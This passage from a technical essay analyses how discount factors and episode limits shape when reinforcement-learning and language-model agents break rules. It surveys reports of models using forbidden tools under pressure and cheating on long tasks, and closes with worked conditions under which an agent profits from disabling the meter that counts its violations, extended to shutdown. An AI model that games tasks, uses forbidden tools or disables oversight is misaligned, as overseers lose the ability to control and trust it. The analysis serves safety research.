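Omitting the outer factor can also reverse what an agent learns. In another of Nota and Thomas's examples, one parameter sets the probability of choosing action 1 in every state, and γ is 0, so only immediate reward counts. At the first step, action 1 earns 2 more than action 2. At the second step, it earns 4 less immediately but raises the sum of the last two rewards from −98 to 98. The correct update gives the second step no weight and moves the policy towards always choosing action 1, which is best. Without the outer factor, the loss of 4 outweighs the gain of 2, and the policy moves towards always choosing action 2, which is the worst possible policy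 with or without discounting.

Safe reinforcement learning programs build on these algorithms, which were not written for safety. *Feasible Actor-Critic* updates its policy on states drawn from a store of past experience and gives late states no less weight than early ones. The method in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) does the same. Neither program stores the step number needed to apply γ^t.

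### What the omission does to the incentive to wait

In the one-state example with γ_r = 0.99, γ_c = 0.95 and both outer factors, the push towards violating at step t is 0.99^t − λ 0.95^t, which turns positive late in the run and produces the waiting policy. Without those factors, the push is 1 − λ at every step, so the program does not directly favour late violations.

If a time-aware learner starts with the same probability of violating at every step, exact updates of this kind raise or lower them all together. With a discounted budget of 1, it would settle near the constant-rate policy and commit about 50 violations in 1,000 steps, compared with 942 under the waiting policy. But the constraint still permits the waiting policy if the program adjusts λ using cost discounted to step 0. Chance or a small trend in the reward could shift violations to later steps.

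The inner discount still matters when an action has delayed effects. Suppose the robot can enter a one-way lane that forces it to cross the pedestrian square 20 steps later. At λ = 1.5, crossing immediately would lose 0.5. Entering the lane gains 0.99^20 − 1.5 × 0.95^20, or about 0.28, so the robot enters it at any step of the episode. It would turn back at the square if it could, because by then the cost is no longer discounted. Equal discount factors for reward and cost remove this incentive, and both *Feasible Actor-Critic* and Moghimi and Ávila Pires use them.

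Equal factors don't help with harm that simply arrives late, such as the complaints in the market example. The inner discount determines whether a shortcut is worth the later complaint, so omitting the outer factor doesn't change that choice. Omitting it also doesn't add complaints that arrive after the episode ends to the total cost.

### Why practitioners leave it out

At γ = 0.99, the outer factor would give the second half of a 1,000-step episode less than 1 per cent of the total weight. The agent would learn almost nothing from those steps, even though the people who run it usually care about the whole episode.

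If the aim is the undiscounted total, the outer factor is 1 and leaving it out is correct, but this doesn't explain why programs still discount inside the value estimates. In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022) tested inner discount factors of 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 and 1 with PPO on simulated robots. Episodes lasted at most 1,000 steps, and the agent received the time as an input. The best factor was always below 1, even though they measured success by undiscounted reward.

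Part of the explanation is that discounting makes value estimates less noisy. To test whether anything else was involved, Zhang and colleagues gave the value estimator extra samples of what could happen next, which should reduce noise. The extra samples did little harm with a discount factor of 0.99, but with a factor of 1 they caused a large drop in performance in four of six tasks. The samples relied on value estimates for states the network had not trained on, so the drop suggests that undiscounted values are harder for a network to generalise.

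If the aim is to maximise a discounted sum, leaving out the outer factor biases the update. Zhang and colleagues propose that the omission can still help because training on late steps improves the network's internal representation of the task. They also built tasks in which the reward changes sign after a certain step, so that late experience is misleading for early decisions. The version with the outer factor did better on those tasks.

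Their experiments include no costs, but estimating future cost with a neural network involves the same noise and the same difficulty with long horizons. Simply setting γ_c to 1 in the value estimates could therefore make a safe agent worse at predicting the costs it is supposed to avoid.

### Discounted training and undiscounted limits

Safety Gymnasium, a common set of test environments for safe agents, usually limits undiscounted cost to 25 units per episode. Moghimi and Ávila Pires describe undiscounted limits as standard in constrained reinforcement learning, and *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* makes the same point about many tasks. But the programs' value estimates use discounted cost, so the effect of a limit of 25 can vary greatly depending on where it enters the calculation.

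*Feasible Actor-Critic* gives the full conversion for an episode of N steps. If d_rate is the permitted share of steps with a violation, the discounted budget is

d = d_rate (1 − γ^N)/(1 − γ).

A limit of 25 violations in 1,000 steps is a rate of 0.025 per step, which becomes a discounted budget of about 2.5 at γ = 0.99. A designer who enters 25 as the discounted budget without converting it allows 250 violations if they are spread evenly, ten times the intended limit. The table shows how the error depends on the discount factor and the timing of violations, for episodes of 1,000 steps with at most one violation per step.

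| γ | Discounted budget that matches 25 steady violations | Violations allowed by a discounted budget of 25, all at the start | Steady | All at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.5 | 28 | 250 | 862 |
| 0.995 | 5.0 | 26 | 126 | 595 |
| 0.999 | 15.8 | 25 | 40 | 65 |

At γ = 0.999, the timing of violations changes their count by a factor of less than three. At γ = 0.99, the factor is about 30, and a correct conversion removes only the tenfold error that arises when violations occur at a steady rate.

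Results in *Feasible Actor-Critic* suggest that an even spread of violations can be a fair approximation. The paper converts a target rate of 10 per cent to a discounted budget of 10 and trains several methods on two navigation tasks. Two of the comparison methods used a single λ for the whole task, and their agents violated the constraint on an average of 9.8 to 12.3 per cent of steps, depending on the method and task. Agents could have reached 77 per cent within the same budget if they had saved all their violations for late in the episode.

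The paper's own method does more to prevent late violations, although its stated purpose is to protect every starting state. In the code, the limit applies to states drawn from all stored experience. To comply fully, an agent would therefore have to keep its expected discounted cost at or below 10 from every step it reaches, not only from step 0.

This rules out long bursts of violations. Over 1,000 steps, the discounted costs measured from each step can total at most 10,000. A violation late in the episode adds nearly 100 to that total, because it counts at its own step and, with shrinking weight, at every earlier step. Violations near the start add less because fewer steps precede them. Allowing for that, the episode can contain at most about 110 violations, compared with 770 under a single limit at step 0.

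In 100 test episodes per task, the method exceeded the 10 per cent rate in 3 episodes on one task and 8 on the other, while the comparison methods exceeded it in 47 to 77. It also earned less reward. Unlike the others, the method has a separate λ for each state, so these results don't isolate the effect of applying the limit throughout the episode.

### An experiment with two ways of tracking a budget

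Moghimi and Ávila Pires test discounted cost more directly. Their agent receives its remaining budget as an input, and the program penalises only the expected cost above that budget. In the main version, the remaining budget falls by one for each unit of cost and otherwise stays constant. An otherwise identical variant also divides the remaining budget by γ at every step, so an unused budget grows as it does in Sauté RL.

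Even the main version discounts its estimates of future cost, but the remaining budget corrects for this as the episode goes on. At γ = 0.99, an agent with 25 units left can treat violations on a quarter of all future steps as within budget. But each violation uses a whole unit, so 25 violations exhaust the budget, however late in the episode they occur.

The test covers six speed-limit tasks, in which simulated bodies earn reward by moving but incur cost when they go too fast, and 16 navigation tasks with obstacles and hazards. For both versions, Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained each agent once on budgets between 0 and 30, then tested it at budgets of 0, 5, 15 and 25. They repeated the training with five random seeds and ran 1,000 test episodes per seed. The discount factor was 0.99 in five of the speed-limit tasks, 0.995 in the sixth, Swimmer, and 0.999 in the navigation tasks.

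The table gives the average undiscounted cost per episode in the speed-limit tasks.

| Task | Undiscounted tracking, budget 5 | Undiscounted tracking, budget 25 | Discounted tracking, budget 0 | Discounted tracking, budget 5 | Discounted tracking, budget 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5.7 | 24.8 | 0.5 | 35.9 | 57.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 4.9 | 25.3 | 2.7 | 92.2 | 129.7 |
| Hopper | 3.6 | 21.7 | 0.0 | 261.5 | 253.2 |
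| Humanoid | 0.4 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Swimmer | 3.9 | 24.1 | 0.0 | 71.3 | 107.7 |
| Walker2d | 5.2 | 25.6 | 0.4 | 249.4 | 273.5 |

With undiscounted tracking, the average cost stays close to or below the budget. With discounted tracking at a budget of 25, it is two to eleven times the budget in every task except Humanoid. In 12 of the 16 navigation tasks, discounted tracking at the same budget kept the average cost below the budget, at about 10 to 24. In the other four, the Circle tasks, it led to average costs of 84 to 90, compared with 5 to 15 for undiscounted tracking.

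Moghimi and Ávila Pires suggest that undiscounted tracking does better because it matches how the benchmark counts cost and because it keeps the agent's input within a small range. Discounted tracking divides by γ at every step, which inflates the effect of early costs, so the agent has to learn to act sensibly across a much wider range of budgets. They leave open whether there is also a theoretical reason to prefer undiscounted tracking.

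#### Do the costs fit a steady rate?

The simplest explanation is that the discounted agents kept to the budget, but as a limit on discounted cost rather than on total violations. At γ = 0.99, a discounted budget of 25 allows 250 violations if they occur at a steady rate, and the agents in Hopper and Walker2d came close to that, with 253 and 274. In Swimmer, where γ was 0.995, the same budget allows 126, and the agents averaged 108.

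Cutting the budget to 5 should then cut the cost to a fifth, or about 50 in Hopper and Walker2d. Instead, Hopper's average rose slightly to 262 and Walker2d's fell only to 249. HalfCheetah and Swimmer also stayed far above the steady prediction. With undiscounted tracking, the same change of budget cut the cost to about a fifth in most of these tasks, so the tasks don't prevent such a reduction. The agreement at a budget of 25 therefore looks like a coincidence.

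The program's rule for adjusting λ may have allowed such high totals. It compares the budget with what the paper calls the episode's cost return, and the paper defines returns as discounted sums. If the variant followed that definition, the rule would not have raised λ for an agent with 250 steady violations.

#### Could the agents have spent late?

Late violations would explain why the budget made so little difference. At γ = 0.99, an agent that waits as long as it needs to and then violates at every step can commit 702 violations on a budget of 5 and 862 on a budget of 25. Five times the budget allows only 1.2 times the violations. The tracked budget stops restricting the agent once it reaches 100, which is enough to cover a violation at every step forever. For this agent, that happens around step 298 with a budget of 5 and step 138 with a budget of 25.

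The results at a budget of 0 also fit this explanation. Zero divided by γ is still zero, so the budget never grows, and the average cost was below 3 in all six tasks. The other totals are far below the maximum that late violations could produce, but an agent need not break the speed limit at every step once its remaining budget allows it. Hopper and Walker2d can also fall over, which ends the episode early.

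However, these agents could delay violations but had no clear incentive to do so. The method uses the same discount factor for reward and cost, so early and late violations score equally in the simple one-state task.

#### Or did they learn badly?

The discounted input evidently made the tasks harder to learn. If the agents had broken the speed limit to gain reward, their reward should have been higher, but it was not. In Walker2d at a budget of 25, discounted tracking led to more than ten times the cost of undiscounted tracking, and the reward was 1,975 instead of 2,995. In HalfCheetah, the cost was five times as high and the reward almost the same. In Swimmer, the reward was 13 with discounted tracking and 158 with undiscounted tracking even at a budget of 0, where the agents had no allowance to save for later.

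The spread between training runs supports this. Hopper's average cost of 262 at a budget of 5 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of plus or minus 248, and Walker2d's interval is nearly as wide. Each agent also used the same network for all budgets, so an agent that failed to distinguish a budget of 5 from a budget of 25 would show similar costs at both.

The Circle tasks provide the clearest evidence, because timing cannot explain their total costs. At γ = 0.999, the last step of a 1,000-step episode still has a weight of 0.37. An agent that stays within a discounted budget of 25 can therefore have a total cost of at most 68, regardless of when the cost occurs or how large it is at any single step. The Circle agents averaged 84 to 90, so they must have exceeded their discounted budget as well. At γ = 0.99, the last step has a weight of only 0.00004, so the same check cannot show whether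 the speed-limit agents also exceeded theirs.

Late spending could explain the contrast between the two groups, but so could the scale of the agent's input. The higher discount factor in navigation leaves less room for late spending and also keeps the input in a manageable range. Over 1,000 steps, an unused budget of 25 grows to 68 at γ = 0.999 and to about 580,000 at γ = 0.99. Both explanations therefore predict more trouble in the speed-limit tasks.

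In the 12 other navigation tasks, the agents kept their undiscounted cost below 25 and so left part of their discounted budget unused. In the six tasks of this kind with the simpler Point robot, discounted tracking raised the average cost by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4 at a budget of 25. This is fairly close to the factor of 1.6 expected from a change of units if violations are steady. But at a budget of 15 the factor was between 1.0 and 1.3, whereas a change of units should have had the same effect at both budgets.

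#### What a record of each step would add

An episode total does not show when violations happen. An agent with 250 violations in a 1,000-step episode may have committed one every four steps, or none until step 750 and then one at every step. At γ = 0.99, the first pattern has a discounted cost of about 25 and the second about 0.05. Recording the discounted total alongside the plain one would therefore help.

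In the speed-limit tasks, Moghimi and Ávila Pires observed agents that moved too fast at the start of an episode, used up their budget quickly and then slowed to a safe speed. They say the costs reflect this behaviour by closely matching the budget, which fits undiscounted tracking and not the discounted variant. Raising the budget from 0 to 25 nevertheless lowered Ant's reward from 3,290 to 3,089, and they suggest that the fast start and the change of pace make movement less stable.

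Theory predicts that the agent will incur cost early when the program discounts reward but not cost. Leaving out the outer discount factor doesn't change this preference, because the agent still discounts from the step at which it decides.

Plotting the discounted agents' cost at each step would distinguish between the remaining explanations. If the agents delayed violations for as long as the budget required, they would incur almost no cost before about step 138 with a budget of 25, and before about step 298 with a budget of 5. If they incurred cost at a steady rate, the line would be flat, and five times as high for the larger budget. If they had learned to ignore their budget, the curve would be the same for both budgets, with violations from the first steps.

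## Behaviour near a known end, in control tasks and language-model agents

Researchers must vary or record the time remaining to test whether an agent acts differently as an episode nears its end. Pardo and colleagues did this with a series of small tasks and simulated robots. Their experiments, which are eight years old, show that trained agents, and not only exact planners, can learn to act differently near a known end. None of the tasks has a cost budget or a forbidden action, so the experiments measure how much risk an agent takes rather than whether it breaks rules.

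### Risk-taking as time runs out

The simplest task, the Last Moment problem, has two states. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can never leave B, and it loses 1 on every further step there. In a ten-step episode, the best plan is to stay in A for nine steps and jump on the tenth. As with the market shortcut, the loss comes after the act, so acting on the last step avoids it.

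An agent that can't observe the time can't carry out this plan. According to Pardo and colleagues, the best it can do is stay in A. This holds for episodes of three or more steps. In a two-step episode, however, an agent that stays or jumps with equal probability at each step earns 0.25 on average, while one that always stays earns 0. The random agent earns 1 if it stays and then jumps, and 0 if it jumps immediately.

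Queue of Cars involves a different kind of late risk. The agent drives behind a slow line of cars, nine places from its exit, and earns a reward of 1 if it gets there in time. At each step it can stay in line, with a 50 per cent chance of moving forward one place, or overtake, with an 80 per cent chance of moving forward and a 10 per cent chance of a collision that ends the episode.

Backward induction gives the steps at which overtaking is worth the risk, if the car otherwise stays where it is. When the car is one place from the exit with two steps left, it has a 90 per cent chance of reaching the exit if it stays in line first and an 88 per cent chance if it overtakes first. From this position, overtaking is better only on the last step. When the car is three places from the exit, overtaking is better with three or four steps left. With fewer than three, the car can't reach the exit and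 both moves have zero value, so the agent has no reason to avoid a collision.

In this task the agent takes more risk because the safe route is slower and there is no longer time for it. It doesn't escape any consequences by doing so, and it has no permit that expires. Counting consequences after the end of the episode would not change its behaviour, since a collision takes effect immediately.

Pardo and colleagues trained their agents with PPO, using the same ten random seeds for each task. The time-aware agents received the remaining time as an extra input. In Queue of Cars, they learned to choose between the two moves according to the time and distance left. Agents without this input could only learn fixed probabilities for the two moves at each position, which depended on the seed.

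The best-known result concerns Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to move forward without falling. In episodes of 300 steps, the time-aware agents learned to throw themselves forward just before the limit, because the extra distance earned reward and the episode ended before the fall could reduce it. Agents without the time input didn't learn to dive. When the discount factor was 1, their training became unstable, and they learned to stay in place and collect the bonus for remaining upright.

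Pardo and colleagues mention that an agent that isn't given the time can sometimes infer it from other inputs, such as the distance a robot has covered. A language-model agent can similarly count the turns in its own transcript.

### Bootstrapping at the time limit

The dive is worthwhile only if the learning program treats the time limit as a real ending. Many programs learn the value of a state by moving their estimate towards

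r + γ v(s′),

where r is the reward just received and v(s′) is the estimated value of the next state. This use of one estimate to improve another is called bootstrapping. As noted earlier, the second term should drop out at a real ending but not at a time limit, and Pardo and colleagues tested a program that follows this rule.

Suppose an upright robot can expect to earn a reward of about 1 per step indefinitely. At γ = 0.99, v(s′) is about 100. It is close to zero for a robot in mid-dive, which is about to hit the ground. The dive would have to gain about 99 units of reward in its last moments to make up the difference.

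Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper and a two-legged walker in this way on 300-step episodes, then let them run for up to a million steps. These agents did much better than standard ones. A Hopper trained on 200-step episodes also learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

In a small grid task, an agent had three steps to reach a goal worth 50 or another worth 20, with a penalty of 1 for each move. The time-aware agent learned to stay put if it was too far from both goals. The agent trained with bootstrapping always headed for the more valuable goal, which is right if the three-step limit applies only in training.

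The same change could be applied to estimates of future cost, though these experiments didn't test it. It would act like the final charge discussed earlier, except that the program would learn the size of the charge from experience. In the market example, complaints follow shortcuts taken earlier in the episode, so the robot could learn to predict one after step 99, provided its input shows which stalls it has damaged. Bootstrapping the reward but not the cost would make matters worse, because the agent's objective would include a shortcut's later benefits but not its later harm.

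### Discounting and endings in language-model training

A language-model agent works in turns. In each turn, it writes text or code and receives the result. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) train such agents by giving each run a single undiscounted score at the end, based on whether the agent completed its task.

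The training method is a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The agent makes eight attempts at the same task, and the program subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. The difference determines how much the program raises or lowers the probability of every token (a word or part of one) the agent wrote in that attempt. If the final score included a penalty for breaking a rule, the penalty would be the same on turn 2 as on turn 40, so unequal discounting would give the agent no reason to delay a violation.

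The length of a run can still affect the strength of a penalty. The original version of GRPO divides each attempt's update by its number of tokens, so each token in a failed 40,000-token attempt is penalised a quarter as strongly as each token in a failed 10,000-token attempt. This can encourage failed attempts to grow longer. A penalty for a violation would also weaken as the run gets longer, but by the same factor for early and late tokens. Lamb and colleagues use a variant without this division.

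The end of the run matters more. In this setup, a run stops when the environment ends it, when the agent declares the task complete or when it reaches a limit of 40 or 50 turns. GRPO doesn't estimate the value of states, so the program has no value estimate to bootstrap from at the limit. Harm that appears after the run isn't counted unless the final check detects it. The operator set the end of the episode in the market example, but an agent that can declare its task complete has some control over when the counting stops.

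Subtracting the group average also cancels any fixed penalty that all eight attempts incur, so the penalty has no effect on training. Lamb and colleagues describe this for agents that all exceed a tight budget. The same would happen if every attempt broke a rule on its last turn. The penalty would discourage the violation only once some attempt in the group avoided it.

### Training agents to stay within a visible budget

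Lamb and colleagues tested whether an agent can learn to make a limited budget last. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on two sets of tasks. In AppWorld, the agent writes code to operate simulated apps, with a budget of turns, tokens or calls to the apps. In BabyAI, it moves around a grid with a budget of turns. The agent saw its total and remaining budget at every turn, so it was time-aware whenever the budget was in turns.

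They compared ordinary training on task success with ten rewards that depend on the budget. In the table, R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, x is spending divided by the budget, and σ(z) is 1/(1+e^(−z)). Λ is a penalty for exceeding the budget, which the program learns separately for each budget size. The last column shows how many percentage points, on average, each method's rate of success within budget fell below the best method's.

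| Reward | Final score | Score for a success at 1.5 times the budget | Average gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trunc | R, with the run stopped at the budget | Can't occur | 7.6 |
| Gate | R within budget, otherwise 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Gate-Neg | R within budget, otherwise −1 | −1 | 6.0 |
| Linear-Cost | R − x/2, with at most 1 subtracted | 0.25 | 3.8 |
| Sigmoid | R − σ(2(x−1)) | 0.27 | 4.3 |
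| Sigmoid-Gate | R within budget, otherwise R + 1 − 2σ(2(x−1)) | 0.54 | 3.8 |
| Linear-Mag | R within budget, otherwise R − (x−1)/2, with at most 0.5 subtracted | 0.75 | 14.0 |
| Exp-Mag | R within budget, otherwise R e^(−2(x−1)) | 0.37 | 4.3 |
| Rate | R within budget, otherwise R − Λ, with Λ at most 1 | 0 to 1 | 7.5 |
| Dual | Linear-Mag's score, minus Λ if over budget, with Λ at most 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 2.9 |

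Linear-Mag did worst, perhaps because its formula gives an agent that is running out of turns a reason to carry on. A success is worth at least 0.5 however far the agent exceeds its budget, while a failure within budget is worth 0. Under Gate, which came second, an agent gains nothing by finishing late. When agents trained with Gate or Gate-Neg went over budget, they did so by comparatively little, although neither penalty grows with the size of the overrun.

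Rate and Dual learn a separate penalty weight for each budget because a single limit on the average would let the agent exceed tight budgets and make up for it by staying under generous ones. The delivery robot was able to exceed its crossing limit on half of its days for the same reason.

Most of the budget-based rewards improved on the untrained models, which often ignored the visible budget. With 36 turns, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model completed 37 per cent of AppWorld tasks within budget, and the smaller model completed 19 per cent. The gains also appeared with budgets not used in training and on ASTRA, a separate set of personal-assistant tasks. No method kept every run within budget. Most comparisons use one training run per method, and when Lamb and colleagues repeated Linear-Mag with two more seeds, the results at some budgets differed by about ten points.

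They report total spending per run, not when the agent spent it, and overspending means using too many turns, tokens or calls. So their results don't show whether agents break other rules as a budget runs out. They do show one way a tight budget could make an agent less careful. Three of the methods for which they counted calls produced agents that made about 1.9 app calls per turn with a budget of 10 turns, but 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. Grouping calls saves turns, but the agent doesn't see any results until it has made all the calls in the group. With two turns left in one training run, the agent decided to put several delete operations into a single turn. This is sensible if the operations are correct, but the agent has no chance to stop after the first mistake.

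### Misuse under deadlines and other pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) mainly tests whether models will take a forbidden action. Each scenario gives a model a task and two tools for completing it. The instructions forbid one tool and explain the harm it would do. The permitted tool always returns an error, so the model has to keep failing, give up or break the rule.

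If the model does neither of the last two within 12 turns, or if it gives up, it receives a message that increases the pressure. A run can include up to twelve such messages and last up to 156 turns, but it ends as soon as the model uses the forbidden tool. One of the six kinds of pressure is time. In these runs, the deadlines shrink from more than six months to less than an hour, and the messages describe growing losses from delay. Other kinds include financial loss and threats to replace the model.

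Across twelve models, misuse occurred in an average of 18.6 per cent of scenarios before any pressure and 46.9 per cent by the end. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest final rate, at 10.5 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, at 79.0 per cent. All six kinds of pressure, not only deadlines, increased misuse.

These totals reflect both pressure and repetition. A model that reaches the last message has had thirteen chances to break the rule instead of one. GPT-4o misused the tool in 4.7 per cent of scenarios without pressure. If that chance had stayed the same at each of the thirteen levels, the total would have been 46.5 per cent, close to the measured 46.1 per cent. For o3, the same calculation gives 25 per cent, more than double the measured figure. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash clearly exceeded its prediction, with a measured total of 78 per cent against a predicted 39 per cent.

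The calculation probably overstates the effect of repetition. If a model is much more likely to fail in some scenarios than in others, it fails in those early, and the scenarios that remain are ones where it is less likely to fail. Even so, the rise in the totals isn't by itself proof that pressure made misuse more likely on any given turn.

Sehwag and colleagues also report that the average pressure level at the first misuse ranged from 1.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 5.8 for GPT-4o. For GPT-4o and one other model, more than 90 per cent of misuse came immediately after a pressure message, which suggests that the messages matter more than the passage of turns. But any new message might prompt the model to reconsider the forbidden tool, so this doesn't show that the pressure itself matters. A neutral request to continue would have been a useful comparison. GPT-4o's figures would fit a model that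 makes a fresh decision after each message, with roughly the same chance of misuse every time.

The deadlines are also part of the scenario given to the model, and don't determine how many turns it has left. As the run goes on, the pressure rises, the transcript grows and the permitted tool fails more often, so the experiment can't separate a response to an approaching end from a response to any of these changes.

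### Rule-breaking in long tasks

Two reports from 2026 describe rule-breaking by more recent models during long tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks of varying length (METR, 2026). It detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using a strategy the task forbids.

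The cheating made it hard to estimate the length of the tasks the model could complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gave about 71 hours, with a very wide margin of error, and left no data for several of the long tasks.

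The model must therefore have cheated in every run that METR could have used for those tasks. This doesn't show that task length caused the cheating, because longer tasks are usually also harder. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. The post gives no information on when in a run the model cheated. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

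OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained for long-running tasks and used internally. OpenAI paused access after seeing failures that its existing tests had missed. It restored limited access after adding new tests and a system that monitors whole runs instead of single actions. According to the paper's summary, such models have more opportunities to take unwanted actions because they are persistent.

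Longer runs can be much more likely to contain a violation even if the model's behaviour never changes. With a 0.1 per cent chance of a violation at each step, about 10 per cent of 100-step runs contain at least one, compared with 63 per cent of 1,000-step runs. A monitor that covers the whole run is useful whether or not the chance per step changes. But if that chance is constant, the last hundred steps need no more attention than the first hundred.

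### Testing the explanations against each other

If an agent breaks a rule more often per step late in a run, the number of opportunities can't explain the increase, but several other causes can. The agent may lose track of an instruction given tens of thousands of tokens earlier. The models in *PropensityBench* answered correctly, in more than 99 per cent of cases, that they were not allowed to use the forbidden tool, but this shows only that they could understand the rule when asked about it, not that it still influenced them after a hundred turns. The late steps may also be harder, so that the permitted methods fail more often. Or the agent may be short of time, like the driver in Queue of Cars.

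None of these requires the agent to have learned that consequences stop counting at the end, or that an unused allowance expires. A researcher could test for such an effect by changing only the announced end. The agent would receive a transcript of 40 turns, with the rule always in the same place, followed by a line stating that 3, 10 or 60 turns remain and a decision in which breaking the rule brings a benefit. The length of the context, the difficulty of the decision and the number of earlier failures would be the same in each case.

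In half of the runs, the task would be unfinished and the forbidden act would help complete it. In the other half, the task would already be complete and the act would earn only a small bonus. Some runs would also repeat the rule just before the decision. The table gives the change in violations expected under each explanation.

| Explanation | End moved closer, task unfinished | End moved closer, task complete | Rule repeated |
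|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten instruction | No change | No change | Fewer |
| Harder late steps | No change | No change | No change |
| Pressure to finish | More | No change | No change |
| Consequences stop counting, or an allowance expires | More | More | No change |

The third column is less certain than the other two, because a reminder might discourage violations whatever their cause. To test whether violations occur late because the late steps are harder, the researcher would need separate runs with the difficult part of the task first. If difficulty is the cause, the violations should occur early in those runs.

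Detecting a rise from 10 to 20 per cent would take about 200 runs for each condition. These should be spread over many tasks, because repeated runs from one transcript would measure only how the agent responds to that transcript. The announced end should also be true. An agent that has learned to expect a limit of 40 turns may not believe that 60 remain, and an agent that recognises a false deadline may treat the situation as a test.

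Prompting an agent can reveal a tendency it already has, but not whether training for a fixed number of turns produced it. Testing this would require training two agents on the same tasks, with a forbidden act whose penalty arrives five turns later. One agent's score would stop at the last turn, while the other's would also include the five turns after it. If only the first agent learned to commit violations in its last five turns, the cause would be the earlier end to scoring.

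## Goal horizon and the incentive to get around restrictions

A robot is penalized each time it crosses the pedestrian square, but if it disables the meter that counts crossings, it takes on the effort and risk once and can then cross without penalty for the rest of the run. The value of getting around a restriction in this way depends on the agent's goal horizon, which is how far into the future it values outcomes.

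### When circumvention pays

Suppose disabling the meter costs K, which covers the lost time and the risk of getting caught, in units of reward. It then brings an extra gain g at each of the n remaining steps. Discounted, these gains are worth g(γ + γ² + … + γ^n), so the act pays when

gγ(1−γ^n)/(1−γ) > K.

The left side never exceeds gγ/(1−γ), however long the run, and γ/(1−γ) is one step less than the effective horizon. The table shows the condition for g = 1 and K = 20.

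| Discount factor | Upper limit on the value of later gains | Least number of remaining steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | Never pays |
| 0.95 | 19 | Never pays |
| 0.96 | 24 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 23 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 21 |
| 1 | None | 21 |

At γ = 0.9, the robot leaves the meter alone even if it will run forever. At γ = 0.99, it disables the meter whenever at least 23 steps remain. In an endless run, the robot switches from leaving the meter alone to disabling it once γ rises above 20/21, or about 0.952.

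The gain g also depends on how strict the restriction is. Suppose each crossing brings a reward of 1 and a penalty of λ. If λ is 0.4, the robot nets 0.6 per crossing with the meter on, so disabling the meter adds only 0.4 per step, and at γ = 0.99 at least 70 steps must remain for this to be worthwhile. If λ is 1 or more, a robot that leaves the meter on gains nothing from crossing, and disabling the meter adds the full 1. A higher penalty therefore discourages crossing but makes disabling the meter more attractive. To prevent both, the operator also has to raise K, for instance by making the meter harder to reach. Any K above 99 is enough at γ = 0.99, but no fixed K is enough at γ = 1 if the run is long.

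### Early circumvention and late violations

Getting around a restriction brings the largest gain at the start of a run, when the most steps remain. In a 100-step episode at γ = 0.99, disabling the meter at step 0 brings a net gain of about 42. At step 50 the net gain is about 18, and from step 77 on it is negative. The market shortcut, by contrast, brings a net gain only in the last ten steps.

| Episode length | Steps at which the market shortcut pays | Steps at which disabling the meter pays |
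|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 10 to 19 | None |
| 100 steps | 90 to 99 | 0 to 76 |
| 1,000 steps | 990 to 999 | 0 to 976 |

Shorter episodes therefore remove the incentive to disable the meter but strengthen the incentive to take the market shortcut. If the operator splits 1,000 steps of work into fifty episodes of 20 steps, the robot has no reason to touch the meter, but it takes the shortcut 500 times instead of 10. An operator who checks only the last steps of each run will see the shortcuts but miss the robot disabling the meter earlier in the run.

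The preference for acting early can disappear if reward and cost have different discount factors. Suppose the operator penalizes disabling the meter through the cost budget, with a penalty of 150 at step 0, γ_r = 0.99 and γ_c = 0.95. In an endless run, acting at step 0 gives a net loss of 51. The best time to act is step 50, when the discounted gains are about 60 and the discounted penalty is about 12.

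### When a short horizon hides the penalty

A lower discount factor reduces the gain from getting around a restriction, but also the weight of any later penalty. Suppose an inspector finds the disabled meter 150 steps later and imposes a penalty of 400, but the robot keeps its gains. The values for an endless run are as follows.

| Discount factor | Later gains | Penalty, discounted | Net gain after paying K = 20 |
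|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | Almost 0 | −11 |
| 0.97 | 32.3 | 4.1 | 8.2 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 88.6 | −9.6 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 344.3 | 634.7 |

An operator who lowers γ from 0.99 to 0.97 to make the robot less ambitious would give it an incentive to get around restrictions that it didn't have at 0.99. A very low γ would remove that incentive, because the discounted gains would be less than K.

A time limit can exclude the same penalty from the robot's return entirely. In a 1,000-step episode at γ = 0.99, if the robot disables the meter at step 850 or later, the episode ends before the inspection. Disabling the meter then increases the return only from step 850 to step 976, so a delayed penalty can also lead the robot to circumvent the restriction late in the episode.

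An operator can choose a discount factor that is low enough to prevent circumvention but high enough for delayed harm to count, provided the harm is not delayed too long. Without the inspector, disabling the meter benefits the agent only at discount factors above about 0.952. Away from the end of the episode, the market shortcut benefits the agent only below about 0.896 if complaints take ten steps to arrive, so any factor between the two prevents both acts. If complaints take 30 steps, the shortcut benefits the agent below about 0.964. No discount factor then prevents both acts, and between 0.952 and 0.964 the agent benefits from both.

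### What the power-seeking theorems prove about discounting

Shutdown is also a restriction, and the payoff condition applies to it if g is the reward per step that the agent would earn by staying on. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out more generally that if a goal takes time to achieve, shutdown before the goal's horizon necessarily reduces how much of it the agent achieves. This is a case of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as survival and resources.

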